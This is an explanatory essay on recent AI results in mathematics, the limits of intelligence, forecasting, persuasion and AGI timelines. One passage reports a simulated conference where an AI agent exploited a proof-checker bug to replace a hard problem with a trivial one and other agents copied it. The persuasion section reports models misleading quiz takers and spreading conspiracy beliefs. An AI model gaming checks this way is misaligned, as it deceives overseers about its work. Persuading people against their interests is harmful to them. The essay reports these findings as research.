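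**The Riemann hypothesis.** There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. It is equivalent to the statement that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt to prove it that still improved a longstanding bound on how many of the zeros lie on that line. On November 20, Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean.

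This proof depended more on human guidance than the others did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right full-scale version. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Claude suggested, among other things, linking a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, with about $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum of length $X$. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people, if any, know all of that well, so combining scattered knowledge probably mattered as much as search.

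Checking 17 million lines took volunteers about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they did:

1. They started from a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in it was exactly Mathlib's statement.
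4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two with a formal proof that they can never accept a false one.

Understanding the work will take longer. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert said that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the systems can't have copied them, and the best mathematicians had failed for generations to solve some of the problems. The simple imitation argument is therefore wrong, at least in mathematics. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone, because it took months of expert guidance, but most of the October results needed only one prompt.

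### Choosing questions and founding fields

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that even if computers completely automated proof, the deepest work would be left to people. Computers took over calculation and then algebraic manipulation, and he sees proof as the next layer, with the choice of questions above it. He published this on August 23, before the largest results.

There are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that proved each true one in a microsecond would still be working through unimportant statements when the stars burned out. Ord adds that a yes-or-no question contains all the information in the eventual theorem except the answer, which is one bit. He values new fields even more. He writes that someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional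 geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them.

Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao also feared that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of new methods. Mathematicians value the problem mainly for those methods, and engineers don't need it solved because they already simulate fluids well.

The best reply to Ord is that a hard proof requires its author to pose many questions along the way. Nobody gave Claude the intermediate statements in the Riemann proof, so it had to pick useful ones from the same astronomical number of possibilities. In August, its failed attempt produced a result on a question nobody had asked it. AI can evidently find good questions when they serve a larger goal. But people had chosen the larger goals, and while a failed proof shows that an intermediate step was useless,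 there is no equally clear sign that a whole field is.

A program might be able to partly judge new mathematical concepts by measuring how much they shorten proofs across a library like Mathlib, since a good concept makes many proofs shorter. No one knows whether training on this measure would lead to anything as fruitful as probability theory. Litt describes a scenario, not a prediction, in which models build theories and pose conjectures from about 2029. Ord himself says AI may acquire these abilities very quickly, and that there is little evidence either way.

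Very few mathematicians have founded a field, so a system could reach human level without being able to found one. Ord's argument matters more for superintelligence, which would have to surpass the mathematicians who have founded fields.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind has hypothesized that an "abstraction barrier" prevents systems trained on human concepts from forming fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, illustrate this with an imagined model that has as much training text as today's models but only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model would arrive at general relativity without concepts like universal gravitation or calculus. If the barrier is real, today's models could become superhuman in speed and memory but still be unable to form fundamentally new concepts.

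The hypothesis rests on Lerchner's view of symbols. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* describes this view: a person first forms a concept from experience and then attaches a symbol to it. A computer handles only the symbols, and Lerchner holds that no amount of complexity lets it recover the experience behind them.

AlphaZero is the best counterexample. It learned from no human games, and Lisa Schut and colleagues found patterns in its network that were missing from human play. Four top grandmasters got better at solving chess puzzles based on these patterns after studying AlphaZero's choices. AlphaZero had therefore formed concepts that were new and useful to experts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that machines have concepts people lack, and proposes inventing words for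 them.

Lerchner could answer that people gave AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the rules, so it never had to divide the physical world into concepts for itself. That is a fair distinction, but it means the barrier mostly doesn't apply to mathematics. Mathematicians can define nearly all their concepts, including those in the fields Ord admires, from a few basic ones such as sets, and a machine can write definitions too.

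The example of the pre-Newtonian model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no scholar in 1600 could have reached general relativity by reading either. That took many people three centuries, and they could use telescopes and run experiments. The comparison shows that a system may need contact with the world to develop new physics, but not that it can't form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning through interaction might overcome the barrier, and that large groups of AI systems could exceed human organisations even if the barrier remained. They add that testing new physical concepts takes time, so progress might slow to the pace of experiments.

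### Where no program can check the answer

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include much of AI research if Patel is right that the results of that research are easy to check. The prediction doesn't cover abilities that are harder to test.

In mathematics, the program Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clear. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. According to Tao, Alpöge and Buckmaster had also spent weeks reworking their earlier, partly AI-written fluid proofs into an acceptable form. So in mathematics, AI has become better at proving results than at explaining them. There seems to be a similar gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in ordinary work. In the same month that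 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Human judges can partly replace a program. People can often recognise a better essay or business plan than they could write, so rewards based on their judgement could take a system somewhat past their own skill. But judges can't reliably reward a plan whose advantages they don't understand, and they may reward one that only sounds convincing.

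Even automatic checks can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. Outside mathematics, where checks are usually much looser, developers would have more trouble telling a real advance from such a trick.

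In many other fields, results can be checked against nature, but only slowly. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured, so human skill at predicting structures did not limit it, but those measurements took decades to accumulate. A medical trial can show that an AI system's treatment works better than a doctor's, but it may take years to produce one result, while Lean can check a short proof in seconds.

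## How much a far greater intelligence could achieve

What a machine far more intelligent than any person could do depends on the returns to intelligence, which are how much more can be achieved in the world for each increase in intelligence. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so more intelligence doesn't help. If forecasting, medicine and politics were like that, such a machine would achieve little more than people do, and it would hardly matter whether one is possible.

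Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, come close to this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's capabilities to grow indefinitely, but argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always gained it through technology. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

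They grant that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people control the rest. In many other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error" because the outcome is partly random, and they think people already perform nearly as well as possible.

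Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. It also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions are not yet precise, since it is unclear how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as limited patience.

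### How far ahead anyone can see

Some events are beyond any forecaster. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially. The forecast stays useful for

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

- $e$ is the error in measuring the starting state.
- $E$ is the largest error at which the forecast is still useful.
- $T$ is the time an error takes to double.
- $t$ is the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast remains useful.

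Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once the error is 128 times its original size. That takes seven doublings, so the forecast is useful for 14 days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would add about 20 days (2 × log₂ 1,000), and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. A forecast for a whole year ahead would need measurements nearly 10⁵³ times as precise as the original ones. Raye adds in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that quantum indeterminacy limits how precise a measurement can be, so extra computing power can't extend such forecasts forever.

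Real weather is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing the errors at the start of a forecast to a tenth of today's size would extend useful forecasts of mid-latitude weather by up to five days, and that little further improvement would be possible.

A limit on prediction doesn't always limit action, though. Nobody can predict each gust an airliner will meet an hour from now, but the autopilot only has to correct for each one as it comes.

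### Hurricanes

Chaos shows that a limit exists, but it does not show that people have reached it. Hurricane forecasts are still improving, even though forecasters already had satellites, supercomputers and decades of records. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. With the doubling time in the example, instruments would have to be about 1.4 times as precise to add that extra day. The model added it mostly by making better use of existing measurements.

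Michael Lowry (2026) compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. In the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center did, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025, so people with AI predicted these storms' paths worse than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can happen in chess. These results cover only part of one season, but hurricane forecasting is a real task in which speed of thought is not the obvious bottleneck.

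### Experiments, materials and hard calculations

Genewein and colleagues list other limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Physics restricts how fast a computer of a given mass can run and how much information a given space can hold. These bounds are extremely high, and other limits would matter much sooner. Bremermann's limit, for example, allows a computer to process about 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram of its mass.

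Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds cures a disease, that testing a compound takes a year, and that a laboratory can test only one at a time. Testing them in random order would take about 500 years on average. A researcher clever enough to narrow the list to ten would need about five and a half years, and one who picked the right compound at once would still need a year. Greater intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but not the time each one takes. Ord's analysis of self-improving AI includes a similar limit, the shortest time a round of improvement can take.

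Building things takes time, energy and materials. A superintelligence with a perfect design for a computer chip would still need a factory to make the chip, and chip factories usually take years to build. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but can't exist in a finite space with finite energy.

Nobody can observe everything, and much of the past has left no trace. Even complete records don't always show what caused something. If people who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Raye points out that in some such cases nobody can tell these explanations apart by observing more. Somebody has to intervene, for instance by giving the vitamin to half of a group at random. A superintelligence that had read everything but couldn't intervene would eventually reach questions it couldn't answer.

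Finally, some calculations become too long for any computer as the problem gets larger. A round trip through 20 towns has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and no known method always finds the shortest one quickly when there are many towns. But this limit applies to the worst cases, and in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. For most purposes, a route close to the shortest would do as well.

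Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits rarely show whether a particular feat is possible. For example, nobody can work out from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1800. Raye, who set out to describe the limits, also expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge.

### Forecasting contests

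Geopolitical forecasting tests the claim of Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability $q$, given everything that anyone could know in advance, a forecaster who states probability $p$ can expect a score of

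$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first part is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70% chance, this error is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22. Being ten percentage points off barely changes the score, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from an excellent one.

ForecastBench is a test that compares AI with superforecasters on questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. An earlier analysis, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress. By July 2026 the gap had mostly gone, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.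 The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

The human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the newest models answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports complaints about this in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Some superforecasters also objected that AI developers can enter many times.

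Another problem is that the AI systems can see the betting price on the market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, which is close to copying. *The copier line* tested whether any entry did better than repeating the price. In 527 tests, 442 entries did worse and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Market prices may already be near the limit of forecasting accuracy, or perhaps nobody in the contest was good enough to improve on them.

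The forecasting site Metaculus runs a cleaner contest, because its ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, and the bots can't see their answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season:

| Season | Bot team's score (0 = equal) |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
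| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck. In spring, the 95% confidence interval for the gap on the 99 questions both teams answered ran from −4.87 to 2.37, according to Metaculus. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Individual professionals still had an edge, with nine of the ten outscoring every bot in spring and four of the ten doing so in summer.

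Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. On August 20, with the contest still under way, they held five of the top ten places, including first. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots, but the results support the new view.

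So AI has caught up with the best forecasters, or nearly so, but nobody has shown that it is clearly better. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than people. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* is therefore premature in counting that prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. But two seasons with a gap near zero are not enough to show a plateau, because a system on its way to far higher accuracy would also pass through the human level.

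### Whether forecasters have room above them

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks the best forecasters may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on box office takings. If thousands of people with money at stake improve so little on simple models, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

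Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so their results are unusually hard to predict. In the sports data, markets scored 0.04 Brier points better than always guessing 50%. Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answered geopolitical questions, scored 0.13 points better than that baseline, so forecasters can evidently predict more about geopolitics than about football scores.

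Alexander also made rough estimates of how good a forecaster could get, by assuming that the next advance would be as large as various past ones. By these estimates, if a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. The figures depend heavily on which past advance is used. One of those used is the progress of chess programs since they first beat the world champion. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

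Forecasts of AI itself are better evidence of room for improvement. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that last summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem this year. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But Alexander writes that these forecasters have underestimated AI every year, although some experts disagree that there is a problem. If the forecasters do err in the same direction each time, a better forecaster could correct for the error.

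The Forecasting Research Institute is also using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can replay a saved game many times from the same position, with or without changing a move, and see the range of outcomes. This would let them calculate the irreducible error in the game, which nobody can do for an election because it happens only once.

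### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it concerns people acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise existing tests because participants have too little at stake. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

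*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 participants. Some took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with people 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and people lowered it by about 8, so quiz takers earned less with Claude.

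Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the quiz takers thought they were serving their own interests. That is true, but most fraud victims think the same about themselves, and Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024. If the prediction covers only people who knowingly harm themselves, it leaves out much of what makes persuasion dangerous.

Other experiments measured opinions:

- Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, its advantage was not statistically significant.
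- Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of television-style advertisements in earlier elections.
- Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by 15.9 points on average.
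- Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested 2,724 Americans. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it when it argued the other way.

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the most useful for judging returns to intelligence. They estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. If this trend continued, gaining ten more points would take nearly two million times as much computing power. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, although this also made them less accurate. People can't recall and type facts that quickly, so speed seems to matter in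 persuasion.

These experiments compared AI with ordinary participants in short conversations with strangers. They show that AI can beat typical people at changing opinions and at misleading others when the stakes are small. They are much weaker evidence of how AI compares with a skilled fraudster or a cult leader who has months to win someone's trust. Such people have persuaded others to give up their savings and even their lives, so persuasion can achieve much more than a ten-minute chat allows.

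### Low limits, high limits and small edges

The returns to intelligence are lowest when a task fixes both what someone has to predict and what they can observe. No one can predict fair coin flips with better than 50% accuracy, for example. Returns tend to be higher in engineering and mathematics, where a clever person can look for another way to reach the goal. A solar cell made of a single layer of silicon can turn at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and the best ones already exceed 27%, so improving silicon alone can add little. But stacking layers of different materials raises the theoretical limit to well over 60%, and some stacked cells have passed 47% under concentrated light.

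Even where the limit is low, a small lead can be worth a lot in competition. A forecaster might face a long series of separate bets at even odds, knowing that the chance of winning each is 54%, the bottom of Alexander's range, while the market puts it at 50%. If the forecaster stakes 8% of their money each time, the typical result after 1,000 bets is about 25 times the original sum. At 62%, the top of the range, staking 24% each time typically multiplies the money about 18-fold in only 100 bets. Yet the forecaster at 54% would have almost the same Brier score as the market, with an expected difference of only 0.0016.

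An AI may already have turned a small forecasting edge into a large profit. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of a forecasting company says that its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Much of the advantage came from the AI's ability to search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and other people's AI systems had begun to compete for the rest. An edge of four percentage points can earn a fortune against people, but it disappears when the competitors are equally good AI systems, much as the best chess programs easily beat grandmasters but mostly draw with one another.

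## What forecasters expect, and which tests would settle the matter

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will outdo human experts in every field range from next year to the second half of the century. Some of this range reflects real disagreement, but much of it exists because forecasters are answering different questions.

Sceptics often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% worked for companies.

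This question was about a method, not a date. Hassabis thinks scaling alone will probably not be enough, so he could have voted with the majority, but he expects AGI within three years. The answers are also old. When the report came out in March 2025, the best models scored under 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, and no AI had yet won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel answered before most of the year's AI results in mathematics.

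Anthropic polled its staff and the American public in August, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it will improve. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models than the public, but they chose to work there and have a financial interest in the company's success.

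### How the wording moves the dates

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

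Requiring AI to master every occupation also makes the forecast dates later. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 98% chance of mastering each of 50 occupations by 2035, and treats them as independent. The chance that it masters all 50 is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In reality the occupations aren't independent, because one advance would help with many of them, but a single difficult occupation is enough to delay the milestone. A Nobel-level discovery needs success in only one field, so Anthropic's staff could be right about 2030 and the institute's panel about 2050.

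Assuming that human-level AI comes this century makes a forecast earlier. Someone who gives 2050 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance that it won't come this century, would have to give a later year without the assumption.

The date people quote also depends on whether they use a forecaster's most likely year or their median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that year as the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, and the next four years 13%, 11%, 9% and 7%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, when the total passes 50%.

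### Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel's forecasts became several years earlier in about three months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was the main reason he changed his mind. He doesn't think current systems are close to human level in general. He tells his critics that these systems are still worse than people at almost everything, but he expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

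The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

On November 27 Patel published a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagree most about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

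Erdil traces the difference to one assumption, the "software-only singularity": that AI can keep speeding up AI research through many large gains in efficiency, even if the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Such a loop could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10 to 20% chance of this in the next three years. If experiments need ever more computing power, a fixed supply of chips would stop the loop early.

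Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. He thinks today's weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, don't have to disappear first, because the automated researchers would remove them. A long list of abilities that AI lacks therefore wouldn't change his forecast much, unless the list included AI research.

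Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier debate, he predicted that US economic growth would exceed 5% a year starting around 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. The dates aren't directly comparable because the milestones differ. But growth would probably pass 5% before machines did all the work, so he seems to expect full automation sooner than he did then.

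Waiting until 2029 would settle less than one might hope. Suppose a listener now gives equal weight to a forecast of 20% and one of 55%. If the explosion happens, the listener should give the higher forecast a weight of

$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.20} \approx 73\%.$$

If it doesn't happen, the weight falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.80), or 36%. Either forecaster could still reasonably say that the less likely outcome had occurred. A better test would be to give automated researchers a fixed set of chips and measure how long each doubling in efficiency took. Shrinking times would support Kokotajlo, and growing times would support Erdil. AI companies have the data to attempt this test, but they haven't published a clean version of it.

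### The record of past estimates

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected earlier polls and ran their own. The table adds the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

| Asked in | Who answered | Milestone | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists | Intelligence at adult human level | Most common answer: over 50 years |
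| 2006 | 123 people at a Dartmouth anniversary conference | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | Over 50 years, 41%; never, 41% |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | Median 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | Median 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 AI specialists and theorists | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | Median 2040 |
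| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047 |

Conferences attract people who already have a view, and only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited replied. The answers also varied widely. The median year was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because a few people chose dates many centuries away. Respondents gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of their milestone, but only a 10% chance that it would follow within two. So most of them expected AI to pass the human level, but not in a sudden explosion.

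At about the same time, the economist Robin Hanson got a very different answer by asking about the past. He informally asked roughly a dozen AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. Hanson therefore expected human-level AI to take two to four centuries, the time needed to cover the whole distance at that pace.

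The method has an advantage, because researchers know their own subfield's past much better than the future of AI as a whole. But it assumes that the pace stays constant. If the pace instead doubled every four years from the start, a subfield that had come 5% of the way in twenty years would finish the remaining 95% in about 17. The pace did pick up in many subfields, including common sense as measured by the Winograd test, as developers trained much larger networks on much more data.

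Recent forecasts about mathematics and language have mostly been too cautious. AI passed the Turing test 15 years before the date the 2009 group gave. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050, but in 2025 a DeepSeek model beat the top human score on a past paper. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil says that in 2023 he was too pessimistic about mathematics.

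Forecasts about whole jobs, by contrast, have often overestimated AI. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI where a program can check the answers and overestimated it where the work is messier, so their record doesn't justify moving every date earlier. Dates for human-level AI depend heavily on the messier work.

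### New games, new jobs

A test of how far AI is from human-level intelligence is useful if optimists and sceptics expect different results. Patel suggests measuring how quickly AI masters a video game it has never seen. Astra has done this in the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but a commercial game can last for dozens of hours and depend on timing, a story and choices whose effects appear much later. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 800 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue*, which many children finish in about 30, even though its training data probably included guides to the game.

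Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Beating a game is easier than learning it as fast as a person does, since a system might practise for thousands of hours first. The strongest test would use games released that week and give the AI the same number of hours as first-time human players. Success would show that the learning seen in ARC-AGI-3 carries over to long, messy tasks. If the AI started well but failed late in the games, that would suggest that memory and continual learning are the remaining obstacles.

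Erdil's other prediction for 2027 is that AI-controlled robots will do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Success would matter most to people who, like Hassabis, include physical skill in their definition of AGI. Failure on both predictions would suggest that progress was slower than even Erdil, the more cautious of the two debaters, expected.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, they are:

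1. Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Answer questions about the characters and their motives in a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from an ordinary description.
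7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no help.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries, with little or no help.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage would count success at eight of the tasks in their bet as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to AGI Society. The bet is still open. AI looks closest on the tenth task, converting written proofs into a form a computer can check, but a computer-checked proof that doesn't match the written one, as in the Navier–Stokes case, wouldn't count.

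Eight successes would be very strong evidence, because no person could do all eight. Failure would be much weaker evidence. A typical adult can manage the film, the novel and the game, and perhaps the biographies. A system that did everything except the three prize-winning tasks would score seven and lose the bet, although hardly any human could match it.

A test based on ordinary jobs would be closer to the definition of human-level AI. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005, which would measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. An employer could run a version by giving an AI a job for a year, with the same training, colleagues and changing instructions as a new recruit. Nobody appears to have published a trial like this across many occupations. Epoch AI's trial in November used separate tasks, so it couldn't show whether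 a system would improve with experience.

Success in a wide range of jobs would be the best evidence that AI had reached human level, at least for paid work. Failure would be informative if the employer recorded how it happened. An AI that made the same mistake in December as in January would need continual learning, while one that learned well but chose foolish goals would lack some other ability. But the test is slow, and several new models would come out before it ended.

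### The Einstein test and models that know only the past

In February 2026 Hassabis suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would test an argument that Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, makes in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Zahavy distinguishes induction, which finds a general rule in many examples, from deduction, which works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He thinks a language model could plausibly deduce much of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of proposing those assumptions, which required abduction because there was too little data to find them by induction.

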